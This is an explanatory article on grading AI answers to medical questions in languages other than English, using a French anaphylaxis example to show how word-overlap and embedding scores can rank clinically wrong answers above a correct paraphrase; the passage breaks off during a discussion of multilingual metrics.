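# Grading AI answers to medical questions in languages other than English: clinical correctness versus wording

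## How wording and medical content come apart

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, answer medical questions in free text and in many languages. Before a hospital or regulator can rely on such a model, someone has to measure how often its answers are right. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) point out that clinical AI in the European Union may come under the Medical Device Regulation, which requires clinical evaluation. The best-known medical test sets, including PubMedQA and MedQA, are in English, so evaluators working in French or German have far less ready-made material. The available automatic graders were also trained mostly on English text.

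### The grading task

A grader receives a question, a reference answer that an expert wrote or approved, and a candidate answer from the model under test (the answering model). The grader then gives a verdict on the candidate answer.

Research groups give graders different options. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, a study of French medical questions, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026) asked graders to decide, yes or no, whether a candidate answer was equivalent to the reference in medical correctness and clinical validity. They chose a yes-or-no format because a physician can decide quickly without a detailed marking scheme, and because finer scales tend to give unstable results. Philipp and colleagues added a third label, "abstain", for physicians who lacked the expertise to judge a particular answer. In *MORQA*, a collection of English and Chinese questions, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues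 (2025) had physicians mark answers as 0, 0.5 or 1.

The studies also differ in how much authority they give the reference answer. Belmadani and colleagues treat it as the canonical solution, and a candidate answer passes if it preserves the medically relevant meaning. Philipp and colleagues showed it to their physicians as guidance only. Yim and colleagues used both approaches. Their English-language raters could overrule the reference, while their Chinese-language raters scored how consistent an answer was with it. This choice determines how an answer is graded when it says something false on a point the reference doesn't mention.

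Most medical tests of language models avoid judging wording by using multiple-choice questions. The model picks a letter, and a script compares it with the key. But such a test measures recognition. A model may pick the right route for an injection from a list of four even if it would not have come up with the answer itself, and there is no such list at the bedside. Belmadani and colleagues conclude that a strong multiple-choice score does not show that a model can handle open questions. The gap can be large: Singh and colleagues, cited by Philipp and colleagues, found that scores fell by 39.43% when they removed the options. Without options, though, somebody has to judge free text again, and two correct answers may share hardly any words.

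### One question and four answers

An invented example in French concerns anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can block the airway or collapse the circulation. The French emergency-medicine guideline *Prise en charge de l’anaphylaxie en médecine d’urgence* (Gloaguen, Cesareo and colleagues, 2016) quotes a median time to cardiac arrest of 30 minutes when the trigger is food and 5 minutes when it is a drug given into a vein. The treatment is adrenaline, also called epinephrine.

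| | French text | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Quel est le traitement d'urgence de l'anaphylaxie chez l'adulte ? | What is the emergency treatment of anaphylaxis in an adult? |
| Reference answer | Adrénaline 0,5 mg par voie intramusculaire, à répéter après 5 minutes en l'absence d'amélioration. | Adrenaline 0.5 mg by the intramuscular route; repeat after 5 minutes if there is no improvement. |
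| Answer A | Injecter dans le muscle de la cuisse un demi-milligramme d'épinéphrine et recommencer au bout de cinq minutes si l'état ne s'améliore pas. | Inject half a milligram of epinephrine into the thigh muscle and do it again after five minutes if the patient's condition does not improve. |
| Answer B | Adrénaline 0,5 mg par voie intraveineuse, à répéter après 5 minutes en l'absence d'amélioration. | Adrenaline 0.5 mg by the intravenous route; repeat after 5 minutes if there is no improvement. |
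| Answer C | Adrénaline 0,5 mg par voie intramusculaire. | Adrenaline 0.5 mg by the intramuscular route. |
| Answer D | Adrénaline 0,5 mg par voie intramusculaire, à répéter après 5 minutes en l'absence d'amélioration ; contre-indiquée après 65 ans. | Adrenaline 0.5 mg by the intramuscular route; repeat after 5 minutes if there is no improvement; contraindicated after the age of 65. |

The reference answer agrees with current guidance. *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Special Circumstances in Resuscitation* (Lott, Karageorgos and colleagues, 2025) recommends 0.5 mg of intramuscular adrenaline at the first suspicion of anaphylaxis, and a repeat if the patient has not improved within 5 minutes. The British version, *Special circumstances Guidelines* (Deakin, Benson Clarke and colleagues, 2025), gives the same dose as 500 micrograms. The older French guideline sets the dose at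 0.01 mg per kilogram up to a maximum of 0.5 mg, so the dose is the same for an adult of 50 kg or more. Its interval differs slightly, with the second injection at 5 to 10 minutes, so a model that answered "after ten minutes" would depart from the reference answer but still be within French guidance.

The reference is also a consensus, with fairly weak support. Resuscitation Council UK's *Emergency treatment of anaphylaxis* (2021) acknowledges that the scientific evidence for the recommended doses is weak, and that they are based on what is safe and practical to draw up and inject in an emergency. The evidence on the route of administration is stronger, at least for harm, and answer B gets the route wrong.

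### Paraphrase, contradiction, omission, invention

Answer A is a *valid paraphrase*, meaning that it keeps all the clinically necessary content of the reference but words it differently. It uses the drug's other name, gives the dose in words instead of figures, and replaces "intramuscular" with "into the thigh muscle". Apart from the shortened forms *l'* and *d'*, the only word A and the reference share is "minutes".

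A also mentions the thigh, which the reference does not. This addition is correct, since Resuscitation Council UK names the outer front of the middle third of the thigh as the best site. Correct additions are not errors, because a reference answer contains only what one expert thought sufficient and leaves out much that is correct and useful. An answer might add, for instance, that the patient needs intravenous fluid early, which Deakin and colleagues also recommend. A grader that deducted marks for such additions would score a better-informed model below one that copies the reference. Extra material can make an answer long-winded or bury the urgent step, but an evaluator who cares about these faults of presentation can score them separately.

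A *contradiction* is a statement that conflicts with the reference or with accepted medical knowledge. Answer B has one, because a single word puts the half milligram into a vein instead of a muscle, which makes it a different treatment. Absorption from muscle peaks at around 5 to 10 minutes, while a dose pushed directly into a vein acts at once. Gloaguen and colleagues give the direct intravenous dose for adults as 50 micrograms, adjusted to the patient's response by a trained team with a defibrillator at hand. The dangers they list for the intravenous route include ventricular fibrillation, stroke, acute coronary syndrome and fluid in the lungs. Answer B's dose is ten times theirs, to be repeated five minutes later. Such a mix-up is plausible. Resuscitation Council UK reports deaths in Britain from inappropriate intravenous adrenaline in patients whose allergic reactions were not anaphylaxis.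 It advises clinics to store the ampoules for muscle injection apart from those for cardiac arrest, so that staff do not confuse route and dose.

Answer C is accurate but has an *omission*, meaning that clinically necessary content is missing from the candidate. It doesn't say what to do if the patient fails to respond. This won't harm most patients, because most reactions outside hospital respond to the first injection and only around 10% of patients receive a second dose. The risk is to patients who need more adrenaline. According to Resuscitation Council UK, a third of the food anaphylaxis deaths in the national register occurred even though the first dose was given in time, and too little adrenaline afterwards may have contributed to such deaths. Whether missing content counts as an omission also depends on the question. C would be complete if the question had asked only for the first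 drug, dose and route. A vague answer can also have an omission, as in "Give adrenaline quickly", which contains nothing false but leaves out the dose and route. Physicians in the German study were instructed to mark an answer as incorrect if it was too vague to judge.

*Invented content*, which researchers usually call hallucination, is a medical statement in the candidate that is false or has no support. Answer D reproduces the reference in full, then adds a false rule that nobody over 65 should be given adrenaline. Gloaguen and colleagues explicitly state that adrenaline has no absolute contraindication in anaphylaxis, even in older patients, pregnant women and people with heart disease. A reader who believed D would withhold the drug from people already at high risk. In British data, deaths from drug-induced anaphylaxis are most frequent in the elderly, and several retrospective studies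 of fatal cases found that missing or late adrenaline was a risk factor for death. The mistake would also add to existing undertreatment, since only about 20% of anaphylaxis cases in emergency departments get adrenaline, according to the French guideline.

The categories overlap, since the age limit in D is invented and also contradicts accepted medical knowledge. A careful reader with no medical training could catch the error in B by comparing the answer with the reference, because "intravenous" conflicts with a word there. The reference doesn't mention age or the thigh, so the same comparison can't distinguish D's false rule from A's true remark about the thigh. That takes medical knowledge from outside the reference. A grader told only to check that an answer is "consistent with the reference" may therefore follow that instruction and still pass D.

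Ranking the four answers by how closely their wording matches the reference puts B and D near the top and A at the bottom, nearly the reverse of the order a physician would want. Yim and colleagues note that valid answers to one medical question can vary a good deal in content and phrasing, and that a response close to the expert's wording can score well even when it is clinically misleading.

### Automatic graders, and how to compare one with a physician

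Physicians' time is expensive, so evaluators use three kinds of automatic grader. Surface scores measure how many words the candidate shares with the reference (BLEU and ROUGE), or how similar their embeddings are, which are lists of numbers a language model produces from each text (BERTScore). Claim checking splits one answer into claims, single medical statements that can stand alone, and tests each against the other answer. A judge model is a second language model that receives the question and both answers and is asked for a verdict.

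Whichever family it comes from, the grader's verdicts need comparing with a physician's on the same answers. Suppose a physician reads 100 candidate answers, accepts 30 and rejects 70, and an automatic grader then goes through the same hundred (the numbers are invented):

| | Physician accepts | Physician rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Grader rejects | 12 | 64 | 76 |

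Accuracy is the share of answers on which the grader and the physician agree, here 18 + 64 out of 100, or 82%. Precision is the share of answers accepted by the grader that the physician also accepted, here 18 of 24, or 75%. Recall is the share of answers accepted by the physician that the grader also accepted, here 18 of 30, or 60%. Accepting answer B lowers a grader's precision, and rejecting answer A lowers its recall. Many papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 67% here.

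Accuracy flatters a grader when one verdict is much more common than the other. A program that rejected every answer unread would agree with this physician 70 times out of 100. Cohen's kappa corrects for that by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater accepts or rejects answers. The grader accepts 24% of answers and the physician 30%, so if their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept 0.24 × 0.30 = 7.2% of the time and both reject 0.76 × 0.70 = 53.2% of the time, for a total chance agreement of 60.4%. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.604) / (1 − 0.604), or about 0.55. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, which is what the program that rejects everything would get. Philipp and colleagues use kappa to compare physicians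 with one another as well as with models, which is sensible because a grader can hardly be expected to agree with physicians much better than physicians agree with one another.

Precision and recall depend on which verdict counts as "positive". The definitions above count acceptance as positive, but an evaluator looking for errors might count rejection as positive and report, from the same table, that the grader caught 64 of the 70 bad answers, a recall of 91%. All of these figures also give every mistake the same weight. Accuracy and kappa would be the same whether the six wrongly accepted answers were all like C, which is true but incomplete, or all like B, which gives a tenfold intravenous dose. To distinguish these cases, an evaluator has to label the wrongly accepted answers by kind of error and count each kind separately.

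## Preparing questions and reference answers in the target language

An evaluator needs questions and reference answers in the target language before computing accuracy or kappa. Sometimes these come from local medical examinations. Otherwise, the evaluator can machine-translate an English test set and then ask bilingual clinicians to correct the translation.

### Local questions or translated ones

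Questions written in the target language suit local practice best. Bazoge (2025) gathered more than 32,000 questions from French medical examinations for *MediQAl*, and points out that guidelines and legal standards differ between countries, so a translated question may pose a different problem from the original. Philipp and colleagues took their German questions from flashcards that medical students use to prepare for the state examination.

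Medical questions in the target language are scarce, especially open ones. For *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), researchers in Abu Dhabi started with 4,989 multiple-choice questions from Arabic-language examinations. They dropped those that made no sense without the answer options and had a language model help rewrite the rest, which left 940 open questions.

A local question set also has no English equivalent. If a model gets 75% on an American examination and 60% on a Swedish one, the Swedish questions may simply be harder. The Abu Dhabi group avoided this problem by translating the Arabic questions into English, so any translation errors were in the English version. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, an open model, answered 57.8% of the questions correctly in English and 50.8% in the original Arabic. A more expensive solution is to write every question in all the languages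 at once. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which native-speaking ophthalmologists did this in seven languages.

Machine translation is far cheaper, and it produces the same questions in every language. *Labadain-MedQA* (De Jesus and Nunes, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate 39,077 medical questions and their answers into Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste. A professional translator translated 100 texts for comparison. Two Tetun-speaking health professionals rated both versions without knowing which was which, and gave the translator's an average of 4.43 out of 5 and the machine's 4.02. The machine's translations are good enough for many purposes, but the gap was statistically significant.

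In *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering*, Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to translate 10,363 multiple-choice questions into Swedish. Other models then searched the drafts for mistakes, a program checked terms against Swedish medical vocabularies, and models voted on the repairs. This process left 67.2% of the items unchanged, repaired 10.3%, and confirmed an error in another 6% without finding an acceptable repair. In one draft, "non-tender" became *ömmande* (tender), which turned a normal finding into an abnormal one.

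No clinician took part in that process. When another model reviewed a sample, it judged the model-written repairs better than the draft 4.3 times as often as it judged them worse. But the share of harmful repairs could have been as high as 17.1%, above the 10% limit the team had set, so the team kept only the repairs a program had made using fixed rules.

Translated questions can still work well for ranking models. Molavi and colleagues tested small models on the translated items and on two sets of questions from the Swedish licensing test for foreign-trained doctors. Eight models that reasoned before answering ranked in nearly the same order on all three sets (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order). For eight that answered directly, the translated items had a correlation of 0.79 with one Swedish set and 0.02 with the other, but most of those models scored close to chance,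 so there was little to rank. All of these tests were multiple-choice, so the answer key was a letter. Translated wording matters more in grading free text, because the grader has to compare each answer with the wording of the translated reference answer.

### How clinicians revised HealMed

*HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of revision by clinicians. Its test set has the same 1,000 items in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Of these, 300 are multiple-choice questions, 300 are inference items, which ask whether one medical statement follows from another or contradicts it, and 400 are open questions with written reference answers. Half of the open questions are ones that members of the public sent to the US National Library of Medicine.

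GPT-5.5 translated the items into Thai, and the other translations came from an existing collection. Over two years, 23 physicians and other medical experts worked on the set. Two of them, both fluent in English and the target language, reviewed each translation. The first rated it from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency and completeness, corrected it where necessary and noted the errors. The second rated the original translation independently, then checked the first reviewer's version and fixed any remaining errors.

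| Language | Words revised | Completeness | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 12.1% | 4.83 | 4.87 | 4.75 |
| Thai | 9.1% | 4.93 | 4.71 | 4.79 |
| Japanese | 5.7% | 4.96 | 4.70 | 4.62 |
| Chinese | 5.2% | 4.98 | 4.73 | 4.51 |
| Portuguese | 2.7% | 4.93 | 4.74 | 4.84 |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 4.63 | 4.50 | 4.57 |
| Zulu | 1.1% | 4.92 | 4.60 | 4.68 |
| Spanish | 1.0% | 4.85 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
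| All eight | 4.8% | 4.88 | 4.72 | 4.71 |

The ratings are high, but they don't reliably show how much revision a translation needs. Swahili got the lowest marks for accuracy and completeness, yet its reviewers changed only 1.8% of the words. German got some of the highest marks and had the most revision, though that figure includes repairs to formatting and character encoding. Each language had its own reviewers, and some people correct more readily than others, so the table doesn't show which languages were translated best. Averages also hide rare, serious errors. Translating "non-tender" as "tender" changes one word in a long case description, and a set could contain several such errors and still average 4.7.

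### Scores before and after revision

Chen and colleagues kept the machine translations, so they could test the same models on both versions. They subtracted any change in the English scores, since English needed no translation. Across 14 models, scores on multiple-choice and inference items shifted up or down by an average of 4.9 percentage points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, more than in any of the better-resourced languages.

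These figures average absolute shifts, so a four-point rise for one model and a four-point fall for another average to four instead of cancelling out, and chance variation inflates the result. The team collected one answer per item and let most models vary their output from run to run. Each multiple-choice source supplied only 75 questions, so a single changed answer moves a score by 1.3 points. The larger shifts in Swahili and Zulu suggest an effect of translation, but many models were weak in these languages, and a model answering at random will change its answers more often anyway.

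The Swedish results also suggest that translation errors matter less when scores are averaged over many items. When Molavi and colleagues put the model-written repairs back in, the gap between English and Swedish scores moved by 0.01 points on average, and never by more than 0.24, over 9,733 items. But those repairs touched less than a tenth of the items, and Swedish has much more training data than Zulu. *HealMed* is the closer comparison for a small set in a lower-resource language, where a difference of four or five points between two languages could come from the translation alone.

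For the open questions, Chen and colleagues tested five models on three sources of questions in eight translated languages, and had GPT-5.5 grade the answers from 1 to 5. Scores were lower on the revised text in 18 of the 24 combinations of language and source, but the differences were small. The average difference for each language was between 0.06 and 0.12 points, and the largest single drop was 0.15, on the public's questions in Chinese. The 24 results are not independent, because the team adjusted all eight languages by the same English score for each source. If an English score rose by chance, all eight languages would look worse on that source.

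### Whether the judge model prefers translated wording

Chen and colleagues suspect that the judge model handles the literal wording of machine-translated questions and references better than natural wording. If a reviewer rewrites a stiff Japanese reference as a Japanese doctor would phrase it, a candidate answer in stiff Japanese will look less like the reference, though it means the same, and the judge may mark it down.

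The revision changed the questions as well as the references, so other explanations are possible. The more natural phrasing may have led the answering models to give worse answers. Reviewers may also have restored details that the translation had dropped from a reference, so the judge could find more details missing from the answers.

To find out, an evaluator could keep the candidate answers the same and change only the reference. The judge would grade each answer twice, once against the machine-translated reference and once against the revised one. Clinicians would grade the same pairs without knowing which reference was which. If the judge's scores fell with the revised reference but the clinicians' scores did not change, the judge would be reacting to wording. If both fell, the revised reference would require more of an answer. The evaluator could then keep the reference the same and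 swap the questions, to see whether the models answer natural phrasing less well. Repeating the test with a judge from another company would also be sensible, since GPT-5.5 both translated the Thai items and graded the answers.

There is evidence of a similar bias outside medicine. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, took 200 reading-comprehension items in each of 30 languages. They paired a human-written text with a version machine-translated into another language and back, and asked GPT-4o which was better. Each pair appeared in both orders, and only consistent choices counted. GPT-4o favoured the back-translated version slightly in languages with plenty of digital text and much more in those with little.

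This makes the suspicion plausible, but it doesn't fully fit the medical results. Zhang and colleagues varied the answers being compared, whereas the revision in *HealMed* changed the questions and references. The largest average shift on the medical questions was also in Chinese, where a bias of this kind ought to be small, so something else, such as stricter references, may be contributing there. An evaluator can check this by running the test with fixed answers, which requires no new output from the answering models.

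### When an English term is correct

Some of the reviewers' changes restored English terms. The Thai clinician whom Chen and colleagues consulted said that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai translation, so the English form is more standard and less ambiguous. If a long chemical name appears in Thai letters, a doctor may have to work out the English original to recognise it. The Japanese clinician generally preferred Japanese terms, though short English forms such as CT and MRI are common in clinical communication. The team spoke to only a few clinicians, so these observations need checking with local reviewers.

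An automatic grader can easily mistake a convention of local medical writing for an error. Suppose a Thai reference answer gives a drug's name in Thai script and the AI's answer leaves it in English, as many Thai doctors would. A program that counts shared words will find no match for the drug's name, the most important word in the answer. A judge model told to penalise mixed languages may also deduct marks. An answer that translates every term would avoid both penalties, but a Thai doctor might struggle to read it.

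Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the judge not to count drug names, standard abbreviations or conventional English terms as language mixing. The instructions also allowed an English name in brackets after the Chinese term for multiple sclerosis. The judge recorded language faults separately, so they did not directly affect the medical score.

The judge still has to identify which English terms are conventional in Thai, however, and it is unlikely to do this better than the reviewers, who could write a short list of accepted terms as they work. The list should depend on who will read the answer, because a term that a Thai doctor prefers in English may mean nothing to a patient, and half of the open questions in *HealMed* came from the public.

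### Drug names, numbers and national guidelines

Drug names can be spelled differently in different languages. GPT-5.4 sometimes left the antibiotic "vancomycin" in its English spelling instead of using the Swedish *vankomycin*. Molavi and colleagues used a program to replace English spellings with those in the Swedish drug register, which it did 156 times. A grader could also easily get accepted spellings from such a register.

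The same program restored 138 units that the translation had lost. A laboratory value without its unit may be impossible to grade. Blood glucose of 5.5 mmol/L, for example, is about 99 mg/dL, and countries differ in which they use.

Decimal commas can cause more dangerous errors. Swedish, like French, writes a comma where English has a point, so "1,000 mg" means one gram in an English text but one milligram in a Swedish one. Molavi and colleagues therefore used a program to convert numbers to Swedish style before using any model to find errors. Of the items, 16.5% needed changes only to number style and typography. An evaluator should convert numbers the same way in reference and candidate answers before grading, and should have a person check any dose that the program can't read unambiguously.

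A perfectly translated reference answer can still be wrong for the reader because national guidelines differ. One example in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) is a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who is otherwise at low risk. American guidelines recommend a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for everyone with type 2 diabetes aged 40 to 75. British guidelines recommend offering one routinely when the estimated ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 10%, and hers is 4.5%. The American reference answer is therefore to start the drug, and the British one is not to. Such differences are common enough that the researchers wrote 731 paired scenarios from 82 clinical topics.

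Bui and colleagues found that most multilingual medical test sets keep the answer key of the country they came from. For instance, two sets built on Spanish licensing questions use the Spanish physicians' answers in every language, and their makers did not consult physicians in other countries.

Professionals disagree about whether an answer should stay the same in every language or follow the medical approaches of the culture behind the language. Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 people working in medicine, language technology or anthropology in Germany, the United States and Spain. Among medical respondents, 65% in Germany wanted the same answer in every language, compared with 43% in the United States. Anthropologists in all three countries strongly favoured adapting answers to the culture.

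At least for guidelines, an evaluator can avoid this argument by naming the country in the question, because the right guideline depends on where the patient is being treated. Bui and colleagues note that a question in Spanish may come from Madrid, rural Mexico or Buenos Aires. If the country is named, the woman in Britain gets the British answer whether the doctor asks in English or Polish. The translated versions then remain comparable, and the same reference answer can be right for all of them.

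### Writing a reference that can be graded

Most references are plain paragraphs that don't mark which parts matter, so the grader has to guess. Chen and colleagues told their judge to penalise a missing detail mainly when the answer needed it to be correct, safe or properly understood, but their references didn't mark such details. In one Japanese case, a model summarised the strengths and weaknesses of DNA sequencing technologies in general terms. The medical expert gave the answer 4.6 out of 5, but the judge gave it 3.8 because it didn't compare the individual platforms. They disagreed about what the question required, which a reference with the essential details marked could have made clear.

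French examiners used to provide this information. Some of the answer keys that Bazoge collected listed the points for each part of an answer, which he removed to make the data uniform. An evaluator who has such points should keep them as a first indication of what is necessary. The French anaphylaxis reference from the first section might look like this after marking:

| Part of the answer | Status | Accepted forms | Errors |
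|---|---|---|---|
| *Adrénaline* | Necessary | *Épinéphrine* | Another drug in its place |
| *0,5 mg* | Necessary | *500 microgrammes*; *un demi-milligramme*; 0.01 mg per kg up to 0.5 mg | *5 mg*; *0,05 mg* |
| *Voie intramusculaire* | Necessary | *IM*; *dans le muscle de la cuisse* | *Voie intraveineuse* |
| Second dose after 5 minutes without improvement | Necessary, because the question asks for the whole emergency treatment | Any interval from 5 to 10 minutes | No mention of a second dose |
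| Outer thigh; early intravenous fluid | Optional | Any correct wording | None if absent |

The table can't list every valid wording, so a grader should treat the accepted forms as examples. Its main use is to record decisions that graders would otherwise make differently each time. It includes the longer interval because the French guideline allows it.

Where practice varies too widely for one reference with variants, it is better to write several. Yim and colleagues, for instance, had more than one expert answer for their questions. The evaluator has to say when each reference applies. If two treatments are sound for the same patient, a candidate answer that matches either should pass. But the American and British answers on statins each need a country label, or a grader could accept the American answer for a patient in Britain.

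Finally, clinicians should check whether the reference answer is correct, as a separate step from checking the translation. The reviewers for *HealMed* rated how faithfully each text carried over the English, so an accurate translation of a wrong answer would earn full marks. A clinician who practises in the country should therefore read the question and reference without the English and judge whether the answer is currently correct there. Guidelines change, and the study with the statin example includes another 630 scenarios based on updates to 140 American clinical topics. Noting the guideline and its date beside each reference makes it easier to find outdated ones later.

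When clinicians reject a reference answer and can't agree on a better one, the evaluator should drop the item in every language. Molavi and colleagues excluded 630 items with unresolved problems from both the English and Swedish sets, so that they still compared results on the same questions.

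## What word-overlap and embedding scores measure

The cheapest way to grade a candidate answer is to have a program measure how closely it resembles the reference, which takes seconds and needs no physician. Most papers report one or more of four such scores: exact match, BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore. However, all four measure resemblance rather than correctness, and on the anaphylaxis question the only fully correct answer got the lowest word-overlap scores.

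### Exact match, BLEU and ROUGE-L

Exact match is 1 if the candidate and the reference are the same string and 0 otherwise, usually after a program has lowercased both and removed punctuation. It works for multiple-choice letters but hardly ever for sentences. In the German study by Philipp and colleagues, physicians accepted 59.2% of one model's answers on items where no model had matched the reference verbatim.

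BLEU was developed for machine translation, on the premise that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional one (Papineni 2002). The program splits the candidate (the text being scored) and the reference (the text it is compared with) into tokens, which in English are mostly words. For every n from 1 to 4, it calculates what share of the candidate's n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens, also occur in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so a candidate gains nothing by repeating a word more often than the reference does. BLEU is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a penalty if the candidate is shorter than the reference.

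ROUGE-L comes from research on summarisation. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even if other words come in between:

precision = LCS / number of words in the candidate

recall = LCS / number of words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × LCS / (words in candidate + words in reference)

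The scores for the four French answers are based on lower-case text with the punctuation removed, split on spaces. The reference has 14 words. Answer B also has 14 and differs in one word, so its LCS is 13 and its F1 is 26/28, or 0.93. Answer A has 22 words and shares only "minutes" with the reference, so its F1 is 2/36, or 0.06.

| Answer | Clinical verdict | Words | LCS | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
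| B | Wrong route | 14 | 13 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| D | Invented contraindication | 18 | 14 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| C | Omission | 6 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| A | Valid paraphrase | 22 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Answers B, C and D are edited copies of the reference, written to show how the scores can put answers in the wrong order. They were bound to score well, so the table doesn't show how often this happens with real answers.

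Answer D loses a little precision because it adds four words, which state a false rule about age. Four true words would lower precision just as much. If the added words were *injecter dans la cuisse* ("inject into the thigh") instead, the F1 would still be 0.88.

Removing punctuation can also hide a dosing error. *1,5 mg* and *15 mg* both become "15 mg", so an answer with ten times the right dose could get a perfect score. Evaluators who use these scores on medical text should at least keep decimal separators.

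### How BERTScore gives credit for synonyms

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed *BERTScore* to fix how word-overlap metrics score paraphrases. In one of their examples, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more words with the reference.

BERTScore compares embeddings instead of words. A language model turns every token in both texts into a list of numbers, which depends partly on the surrounding words. The program then calculates the cosine similarity between each candidate token and each reference token, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The rest of the calculation resembles ROUGE-L:

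recall = average, over the reference tokens, of each token's highest similarity to any candidate token

precision = average, over the candidate tokens, of each token's highest similarity to any reference token

F1 combines the two as before. Answer A should do better on this score, since *épinéphrine* and *adrénaline* appear in similar sentences and probably have similar embeddings. An evaluator can also give rare tokens more weight, so *intramusculaire* counts for more than *par*.

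Raw BERTScores are easy to misread because they fall in a narrow band near the top of the scale, even though cosine similarity can in theory range from −1 to 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version. They pair a million random sentences in a language, take the average score b, and convert each score to (score − b) / (1 − b). The ranking of systems stays the same, but an answer unrelated to the reference now scores about 0.

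That baseline doesn't exist for every language. *CrisiLangs* (2026), a study of computer-written crisis warnings in five languages, used raw scores because Bulgarian and Greek lack one, and all its averages fell between 0.865 and 0.925. A raw BERTScore of 0.87 may therefore be close to what a poor answer would get, and it doesn't mean that the answer is 87% right.

### Why negation, dose and route barely change the score

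A language model learns its embeddings from the contexts in which words appear. "Intramuscular" and "intravenous" appear in similar contexts, next to drug names, doses and the word "injection", so their embeddings tend to be similar. An embedding score therefore gives credit for *épinéphrine* where the reference answer has *adrénaline*, but also for *intraveineuse* where it has *intramusculaire*.

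Averaging over all the words then shrinks the remaining difference. Suppose 13 of the 14 words in answer B match perfectly and *intraveineuse* has a similarity of 0.8 to *intramusculaire* (an invented figure). The average is 13.8/14, or 0.99. Even a similarity of 0 would give an average of 0.93, and in a 200-word answer the wrong route could lower the score by only 0.005.

Negation causes a similar problem. Adding "no" to "evidence of tumour" reverses the finding, but all the other words still match. In some languages, the negation is part of the word it negates. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives the example of *chodí* ("goes") and *nechodí* ("does not go"), and predicts that sentences differing only in that prefix will get a high similarity score.

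Embedding models also represent numbers poorly. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The test used English financial text and was harder than grading a dose, because the models had to represent that 20 is more than 15, while a grader only has to register that two numbers differ. But the models also treated 8% and 0.08 differently, which suggests they may also fail to recognise that 500 micrograms and 0.5 mg are the same dose.

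*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the scores on English radiology reports. A language model rewrote reports with one change at a time, and clinicians checked the resulting 400 pairs. Half the changes were clinically dangerous, such as moving rib fractures from the left side to the right or turning a 3 cm mass into an 8 cm one. The other half were harmless, such as a new word order.

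| Score (out of 100) | Dangerous changes | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |

All three scores were higher for the dangerous changes than for the harmless ones, partly because the team deliberately kept more of the surrounding text in the dangerous pairs. Even without that comparison, the BERTScores for dangerous changes were high: 97.7 for errors of negation, 99.1 for errors of size or distance, and 99.5 for errors of location.

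### What changes with the language

Word-overlap scores depend on how software splits text into words, and much of that software assumes English. The usual Python package for ROUGE, rouge_score, keeps only Latin letters and digits by default. *CrisiLangs* found that about 2% of Bulgarian tokens and 5% of Greek ones survived this filter, and those were digits and names in Latin script. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) warns that another popular package can give scores at or near zero for non-Latin scripts unless the user supplies a tokenizer, the program that splits the text. With such settings, a Thai or Arabic medical answer would get its score from its numerals and any drug names left in English. An evaluator should test the software on two identical answers in the target language, which ought to score 1, and inspect the tokens it produces,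 including those with accented letters in French.

Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words. If a program splits on spaces, a whole Chinese sentence becomes one token, and a single changed character reduces the score to 0. Many evaluators split Chinese into characters instead, but then a wrong answer can get credit for characters it shares with the right one. "Intramuscular injection" is 肌肉注射 and "intravenous injection" is 静脉注射. The last two of the four characters are the same, so the wrong route gets half credit.

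Splitting text with a program that finds word boundaries comes closer to how ROUGE works in English. *MedRECT* (2025), a test of whether models can correct errors in Japanese and English clinical texts, uses one called MeCab for its Japanese scores. Different programs place boundaries differently, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both split the text the same way.

Other languages put spaces between words, but the words change form. A German answer may have *Adrenalininjektion* where the reference has *Injektion von Adrenalin*. Both mean an injection of adrenaline, but they share no words. Arabic attaches the article and some prepositions to the noun, so the same noun may not match between the answer and the reference.

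*Beyond N-Grams* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) measured how much this matters for news summaries in eight languages. The researchers took summaries written by two language models and deliberately damaged a third of them. Raters then marked the summaries for completeness and coherence, and the researchers calculated how well each automatic score correlated with the ratings. A correlation of 1 means the score and the ratings rise together perfectly, 0 means no relation, and a negative figure means summaries rated higher tend to get lower automatic scores.

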